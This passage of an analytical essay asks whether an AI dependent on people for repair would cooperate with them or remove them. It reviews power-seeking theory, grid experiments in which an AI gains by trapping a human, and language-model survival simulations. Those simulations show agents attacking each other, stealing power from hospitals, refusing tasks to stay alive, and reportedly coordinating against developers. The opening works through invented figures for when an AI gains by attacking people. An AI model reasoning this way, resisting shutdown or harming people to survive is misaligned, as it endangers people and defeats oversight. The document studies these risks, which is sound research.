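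This also makes confinement less attractive, because confining people reduces the danger they pose to the AI but gives up much of the insurance they provide. People in a prison run by the AI could hardly restart it after it failed, since they might be unable to open the doors. To be useful in an emergency, they would need their own tools, knowledge and freedom of movement, which they would also need to attack the AI.

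Trying to remove people is also risky. Suppose the AI has two repair systems, people add a danger of 2 per cent per decade, and an attack on them has a 5 per cent chance of ending in the AI's destruction. After subtracting the 0.9 points of insurance people provide, keeping them adds a net risk of about 1.1 points per decade. If the AI cares only about the next twenty years, attacking isn't worth the risk. But it takes the risk of an attack only once, while the danger from people continues, so after about five decades the net risk it has avoided exceeds 5 points. Looking further ahead makes this AI more likely to attack, although Neyer expected the long run to favour cooperation.

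The AI might do better still to wait, because its chance of surviving an attack could improve over those decades and it would keep the insurance until then. These figures are all invented, and an AI might have little idea of the real ones. The chance of a fault that had never happened before would be especially hard to estimate, and people's lasting value as insurance depends mostly on that chance.

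### Cooperation under harsh conditions in nature

Animals and plants face similar risks, and many of them cooperate more when conditions get harsher. *Environmental adversity and uncertainty favour cooperation* (Andras, Lazarus and Roberts, 2007) gives examples from many species. Alpine plants compete less with their neighbours in colder, higher places. Fish form more cohesive or larger groups where there are more predators, and young mole-rats stay with their families for longer in dry areas.

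Andras and colleagues explain in two steps why harsh environments lead to more cooperation. First, animals in a harsh environment ignore small amounts of food because gathering them takes too much effort or is too dangerous. Those amounts count as nothing, so the food supply is effectively more variable for the animal. This holds only if more than half of the available food is still worth gathering. Second, they use a computer simulation to show that a more variable supply leads to more cooperation.

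Each simulated population began with about 1,500 agents, each with its own tendency to cooperate or compete. At every step, an agent met one of its ten nearest neighbours in a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators shared a gain equally. If only one cooperated, the other took the whole gain and the cooperator ended up worse off than if both had competed. Chance also affected how much each agent received, and agents without enough resources to live on died. The survivors had offspring that started near their parent and inherited its tendency to cooperate, with small random changes. Andras and colleagues ran 20 populations at each of three levels of uncertainty, for about 17 average lifetimes. In the populations that survived, cooperation settled at a higher level where resources were more uncertain.

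They have no mathematical proof of why this happened, but they suggest that cooperation works like insurance. Suppose two fishermen each have a 10 per cent chance of catching nothing each day. If they fish alone, each goes hungry one day in ten. If they share and their luck is independent, both go hungry only one day in a hundred. Biologists call this risk pooling, and the same arithmetic applies to the AI and its human backup.

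Some of the simulation's assumptions fit people and AI quite well. An AI and the people around it would deal with each other repeatedly, and their luck would differ even more than that of two fishermen, since they are vulnerable to different problems, such as disease and software faults. This makes the pool more valuable to both sides if each can supply what the other lacks. People can repair an AI, and an AI can help people grow food or find medicines.

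Other assumptions in the simulation don't fit AI systems and people. All the simulated agents are of the same kind, and none can redesign itself to need its neighbours less. An AI could depend less on people by building another repair system. The simulated agents also don't plan. Cooperation spreads over many generations because cooperative agents leave enough descendants, while an AI might work out in advance when it would gain by no longer cooperating. Offspring also start life close together, so cooperators often meet relatives, and Andras and colleagues accept that this may have contributed to the result. Like Hamilton's rule, this process would favour cooperation between copies of an AI but not between AI systems and people.

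*Dying to cooperate* (Ibbotson, Jimenez-Romero and Page, 2021) uses a different model, the stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch smaller prey alone. Only cooperative hunters survived in the harshest environments. In favourable ones, they did worse when their partners failed to join them, but once hunters could tell each other their intentions, cooperators did better in almost all conditions. People and AI systems can certainly communicate, but it is harder to meet the game's condition that neither side can catch the stag alone, which holds for an AI only while some essential task requires people.

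The evidence from humans is mixed. According to *Childhood environmental adversity is not linked to lower levels of cooperative behaviour*, questionnaires and field experiments fairly consistently suggest that people from harsh environments cooperate less, but the paper itself reports no such link in economic games. *Environmental adversity is associated with lower investment in collective actions* offers a possible explanation for lower cooperation. Risk pooling may work well in small communities where people mostly deal with relatives. In larger populations, people meet more strangers who might cheat them, and hard times may make cheating more likely. People and AI systems would be more like strangers than relatives, and neither could easily check whether the other was holding something back.

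In human groups, the effect of hardship on cooperation also depends on its cause. Andras and colleagues cite evidence that people show the most solidarity with their own group when it is threatened. A drought or a solar storm might bring people and an AI together, since it would threaten both. If the AI were the threat, the same tendency would lead people to cooperate with each other against it.

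## How agents behave in simulated and physical tests

Many calculations of how an AI would treat people are based on invented figures, but researchers have also run experiments. Some researchers compute the best possible behaviour for simple agents in small mazes. Others let language models control characters that need food or power to survive, and record whether the characters share, steal or harm people.

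In the mazes, a program calculates the moves that best serve the agent's goal. A language model's behaviour is harder to interpret. If it shares food, it might be reasoning instrumentally, having worked out that sharing will help it. It might instead share because characters in human stories often do, or because of how the researchers worded its instructions.

### Measuring how much an agent can do

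Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define POWER as how well an agent can do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals. The agent moves from state to state and receives a reward in each. Its goal is a reward function R, which gives every state a number. The formula is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's present state, V* is the largest total reward it can get from there, and E is the average over all the goals it might have. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a reward n steps away counts γⁿ times as much as one now. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent did nothing to earn it. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step.

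Suppose each room in a building is worth a random amount between 0 and 1 to a robot, and γ is 0.5. Three of the states that Turner and colleagues analyse then correspond to these situations:

| The robot's situation | POWER |
|---|---|
| Its battery is dead, so it stays where it is forever | 0.50 |
| It can stay in its room or visit the next one, but must come back to recharge after each visit | 0.61 |
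| It can stay in its room or move to the next one for good | 0.67 |

A random number between 0 and 1 averages 1/2, and the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3. The robot that has to recharge has a POWER between these two values, (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), because it can spend only every other step in the next room, even if that room is better.

Turner and colleagues prove that in many environments where something could shut down or destroy an agent, most goals make it optimal to keep a range of options available. A robot with a dead battery has no options. But the result depends on which goals we consider. For example, a robot whose only goal was to sit in the room where its battery died would lose nothing by running out of power.

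### A human and an AI on the same grid

Edouard Harris and Simon Suo extended POWER to two agents that share a grid. Agent H stands for a human and agent A for a powerful AI. Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, describe how they trained the agents:

1. They gave H a random goal and calculated its best behaviour while A moved at random.
2. They fixed H's behaviour, gave A a goal, and calculated A's best behaviour in response.
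3. They repeated this for many pairs of goals and worked out each agent's average success from every arrangement of the two on the grid.

H has no chance to adapt to the trained version of A. This represents an AI that learns so much faster than people that they barely change in comparison.

The correlation between the two agents' POWER values measures whether their subgoals are aligned. A correlation of 1 means the arrangements most useful to H are also the most useful to A, while a negative correlation means arrangements that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other.

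On a grid of nine cells, agents with identical goals had a correlation of 1. When their goals were unrelated, the correlation was about −0.5, and H was best off in the centre, where it had the most options, with A stuck in a corner. Harris and Suo then varied how similar the goals were by making them identical in some pairs and unrelated in the rest. The correlation rose to zero when about one pair in five was identical, though a different way of mixing the goals could move this threshold.

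Unrelated goals led to conflict, even though the agents could pass through each other, because each agent's goal covered the positions of both. For instance, A might get its highest reward when H is in the top left corner, while H might want to be somewhere else. If each agent cared only about its own position, neither could affect the other's rewards, and the correlation would be exactly zero. The conflict on this grid therefore comes from the agents' random preferences about each other's positions. This makes it weak evidence about indifferent AIs, which would not care where the human was.

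### When the agents can block each other

Harris and Suo then moved the two agents to a maze of 31 cells and tested them with and without a rule against sharing a cell. With the rule, an agent standing in a corridor blocked it. The agents' goals were unrelated throughout.

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

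The short-sighted agents count a reward two steps away at only 1 per cent of its value, so they care mostly about their next move. Once they could block each other, both lost options by standing side by side. In one arrangement, with A next to H in a corridor, H's POWER fell from 0.680 to 0.640. This gave both agents a reason to keep their distance, which made their interests overlap a little more, though this is closer to leaving each other alone than to helping.

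The far-sighted agents' interests diverged further. The maze has a dead-end corridor, and A's POWER was highest when H was inside it and A was close enough to block the way out, because A gained from being able to trap H. Harris and Suo noticed that this advantage appeared quite suddenly once γ rose above about 0.9. In this maze, long-term planning gave A a way to gain at H's expense, whereas Neyer expected such planning to favour cooperation.

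This test bears most directly on embodiment, because two bodies can't be in the same place and an agent can use its body to confine another. The rule against sharing a place also gives even an AI that cares only about its own position a reason to take account of the human, who might be in its way.

However, the bodies in the maze only take up space. They never wear out, and H has nothing to offer A, so A could not gain by keeping H safe. A has also learned exactly how H behaves. Neyer objected to much the same simplifications in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model.

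We could make A depend on H by having A stop forever unless H reached it every twenty steps. A would then do worse in arrangements where H was far away or cut off, so their interests would overlap more. But A might do best by trapping H in the cell next to it. The experiment could show whether dependence gives an AI a reason to value a person's freedom or only to keep them nearby.

Harris and Suo say their findings show that these effects can happen but are far from a systematic study. In a maze this small, a single corridor can change the result. Their agents also behave optimally for their training conditions, as Turner's do in general, whereas a real AI has to learn from limited experience and might never discover how to exploit the corridor. POWER measures how useful a position would be, but an agent with one particular goal might go elsewhere.

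### Language models without food

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language models in a world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which agents gather food on a grid. An agent used two units of energy to move and one to stay still, and died when it ran out. Each food source gave it 50 units. It could give energy to nearby agents, kill them and take their energy, or use 150 units to reproduce. Masumori and Ikegami told the models these rules but gave them no goal.

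In a world with up to 60 agents, where food kept reappearing, the models behaved quite differently. GPT-4o shared often and attacked occasionally. Gemini-2.5-Flash tended to attack more when it shared less. GPT-4.1-mini often tried to reproduce and shared little.

Masumori and Ikegami then tested extreme scarcity by placing two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. They repeated the test with one added sentence telling each agent it was a player in a simulation game. The table gives the percentage of trials with an attack or with sharing.

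| Model | Attacks | Sharing | Attacks, told it was a game | Sharing, told it was a game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0 | 83 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests six trials per setting, and the spread of the results fits that too. If so, GPT-4o's 83 per cent is five attacks in six trials, and its 17 per cent is one. Even if the extra sentence made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, although Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive.

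The test also gave the agents little opportunity to cooperate. An agent that stayed still would last about 20 steps, and killing its neighbour would give it about 20 more. Sharing energy would extend the recipient's life but shorten the giver's. Finding food was the only way for both to gain, and in many trials they searched together until both starved. The attack and sharing rates therefore measure how often a model robs or helps another in an emergency, not whether it cooperates when both sides would benefit.

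### Where the survival behaviour came from

Masumori and Ikegami think the models absorbed habits of survival from human writing, which is full of them. They also suggest that GPT-4o's attacks may reflect a genuine survival instinct, because it attacked less when an added sentence told it that it was playing a game. But the model could equally have been matching its behaviour to the kind of story it seemed to be in, since the added sentence didn't change how much energy it had or how it could get more.

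The instructions may also have encouraged a human-like response. They mentioned dying and killing, and asked each agent to describe its "thoughts and feelings". Milder wording, such as "attack" instead of "attack and kill", led to similar behaviour in preliminary trials, so that phrase was probably not the cause. But the agents had no stated goal, so staying alive wasn't instrumental unless the model supplied a goal of its own.

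Another of their experiments did give the agents a goal, which was to fetch treasure within 20 steps. GPT-4o always complied when the path was safe, but did so in only a third of the trials when the path crossed poison that would soon kill the agent. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro complied every time, even when they had to cross the poison.

GPT-4o's refusal looks like self-preservation, but not the kind instrumental convergence predicts. An agent that wanted only the treasure would gain nothing by staying alive without it, so it should have risked the poison if there was any chance of getting through. If it expected to die on the way, neither going ahead nor refusing would have got it the treasure. GPT-4o might have valued survival for its own sake, or done what a sensible character in a story would do.

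### Whether hardship leads to trade

*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) varied the pressure more gradually. Sixteen agents, all run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gathered food on an 81-cell grid and could trade with or attack each other. The amount of food they needed each turn differed between games, and the instructions contained no advice about strategy.

| Food needed per turn | Trades | Attacks | Length of game in turns | Trades per turn |
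|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (two games) | 11 and 12 | 76 and 85 | 60 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 12 | 63 | 60 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 29 | 61 | 60 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 16 | 39 | 58 | 0.3 |
| 7 | 8 | 19 | 20 | 0.4 |

Pasichnyk concludes that cooperation peaks under moderate pressure, and compares this to the Yerkes–Dodson law in psychology, which holds that people perform best when they are neither bored nor panicking. But the harshest game had few trades partly because most of the agents soon died. Per turn, they traded about twice as often as agents in the easiest games. That higher rate fits the finding of Andras and colleagues that harsh, uncertain conditions favour cooperation, but it could easily be chance, since there was only one game at each of the harsher levels.

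Attacks outnumbered trades in every game, and at most four of the sixteen agents survived each one. The two Claude models that Masumori and Ikegami tested never attacked, so the rules of the simulation may matter as much as the model family.

Pasichnyk also ran one game in which food was easy to get and the agents competed for mates. None of the agents attacked. Because he changed the size of the grid and the available actions at the same time, we can't tell which change prevented attacks.

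### Changing only the goal

An experiment by Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, comes closer to the situation of a machine that needs others to repair it. Five small language models earned energy by answering exam questions, and spent it on every word they generated. A model that generated T tokens (words or parts of words) paid

C = 0.015 × T × √S

where S is its size in billions of parameters. An answer of 1,000 tokens cost a model of size 4 about 30 units and a model of size 9 about 45. Correct answers earned between 200 and 800 units, shared among all the agents that solved the same question. A model that ran out of energy shut down, and could restart only if another model donated some.

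Hansen and colleagues compared two versions of a test that differed mainly in one sentence of the instructions. They told each model to maximise its own energy in one version and the group's total energy in the other. With the group goal, models began donating energy to restart others, sometimes shutting themselves down in the process.

This shows how strongly a stated goal can affect behaviour. The donations are not evidence that cooperation is a convergent subgoal, however, because the final goal of increasing the group's energy already includes the others. The selfish version is a better test, since a selfish model might still help others so that someone could restart it later. But the three smallest models stayed active for all 30 rounds in every selfish game with the standard rules, so they never needed rescuing and would have gained little from keeping potential rescuers running.

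In another variant, Hansen and colleagues let the models sabotage each other at little loss to themselves, and they rarely did. When told to act selfishly, though, models sometimes gave others self-serving advice. Counting only attacks could therefore make a group of agents look more cooperative than it is.

### Taking power from hospitals

Unlike these simulations, *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) included people whom the agents could harm. Four copies of the same model had to survive for 13 turns, using one unit of power per turn. They could draw on a shared battery, give power to each other, or take ten units at a time from a forbidden grid. Their instructions included a warning that the grid supplied human homes and hospitals and that using it would harm people.

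Mohammadi and Yavari ran 570 simulations with 11 models at three levels of power scarcity. Claude-3.5-Haiku and Gemini-Flash-1.5-8B almost never used the forbidden grid. Qwen-2.5-72B used it about 20 times per simulation when power was plentiful and 31 times when power was scarce. Gemini-2.0-Flash agents used the grid on 47 per cent of their turns when power was plentiful and 69 per cent when it was scarce. Five of the 11 models changed their behaviour significantly with the level of scarcity.

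Most of the theft did not help the agents survive, though these results may look like agents sacrificing people to stay alive. Each agent needed at most 13 units for the whole simulation, so taking power from the grid twice would have been more than enough. Each copy of Qwen took it nearly eight times on average when power was scarce. When power was plentiful, every agent started with enough to last until the end.

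These agents had to last only 13 turns, so they had less reason to hoard than an agent with an uncertain future might have. Poor planning, or a habit of collecting whatever a game offers, would explain the repeated thefts better than careful instrumental reasoning, but the people in the hospitals would lose power either way.

The agents also cooperated poorly with their own copies and almost never gave each other power. Only about half of those that behaved ethically survived, although everyone could have lived if each agent had drawn 2.5 units from the shared battery. Sharing the same design was not enough to make the agents cooperate in this test, although several writers expect AI systems to cooperate more easily with copies of themselves than with people.

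Mohammadi and Yavari then gave the agents simulated feelings. The program told an agent that it felt guilty after it used the forbidden grid and satisfied after it helped another agent. When power was scarce, Gemini-2.0-Flash's use of the forbidden grid fell from 69 to 15 per cent of turns. Some agents apologised or gave away power without being told to.

This has some bearing on the idea that sharing people's needs could make an AI considerate, but the feelings were sentences in the model's instructions and had no connection to a body. The agents may have been imitating how guilty people behave. With Gemini-2.0-Flash, putting similar moral guidance in the instructions from the beginning worked about as well, with 8.5 thefts per simulation compared with 8.2 when the agents were given feelings. With Qwen, the guidance worked much less well, with 20.8 thefts compared with 6.9 for the feelings.

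### Telling reasoning from imitation

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compares language models with human players in a repeated game where each player's choices affect their neighbours. The models could match people's overall level of cooperation without matching how much individuals differed or how players adjusted to what their neighbours did. This casts doubt on whether language models copy people closely enough for their behaviour to show how people would act. Adding some agents that acted at random suggested that inconsistent behaviour might be an important part of human cooperation.

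Two groups can cooperate equally often for different reasons. To test whether a model is reasoning about consequences, researchers could change the consequences without changing the story. For example, they could tell an agent in some trials that its neighbour can repair it, and in others that the neighbour can't. A model that reasons instrumentally should treat the neighbour better when the neighbour can repair it. Researchers could also change only the story, as Masumori and Ikegami did when they mentioned a game. Instrumental reasoning gives a model no reason to react to that change, unless the model takes the new wording as information about what it should be trying to achieve.

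Mohammadi and Yavari did change the consequences by making power scarce. Some models responded, which suggests they took account of their situation, but the amounts they stole suggest they calculated badly. Most models in these studies are small or were old by late 2026, so a newer one might plan much better. Better planning could lead a model to share the battery or to take exactly what it needed from the hospitals.

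### From simulated bodies to physical ones

In all of these simulations, an agent's body is a number that the researchers can reset. Studies with robots could test the question more directly, but they face similar problems. Mohammadi and Yavari describe a 2025 framework by Chen and colleagues that tests language models in survival scenarios where humans and robots are on unequal terms. Behaviour varied between models, and changing the instructions easily swayed it.

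Giving a model a real robot to control would not be enough either. Heylighen points out that today's robots need little more than a charged battery. If one resisted being switched off, that would be evidence about self-preservation, but not much evidence about whether the robot would help the people who maintain it. Harm to people would also be hard to interpret, because a robot can injure someone by misjudging a distance or by putting its own survival first.

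Reports in 2026 described software agents coordinating with one another against their developers' instructions, but these reports are weak evidence about embodied agents. An agent that exists for a single task doesn't have to plan for who will replace its processors when they wear out. People maintain its hardware whatever it does, so it has nothing to gain by protecting people. Agents that cooperate with each other might still treat people badly, as Ngo warned.

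A more informative physical test would run for months. Researchers could give a robot a motor that wears out, let it learn that only one technician can replace it, and measure how often it helps her even when this interferes with its own task. They could then introduce a machine that does the same repair. If the robot had been helping for instrumental reasons, it should help her less once it learned that the machine was reliable. If it went on helping as before, it might care about her, be imitating a good colleague, or have worked out that the researchers were watching.
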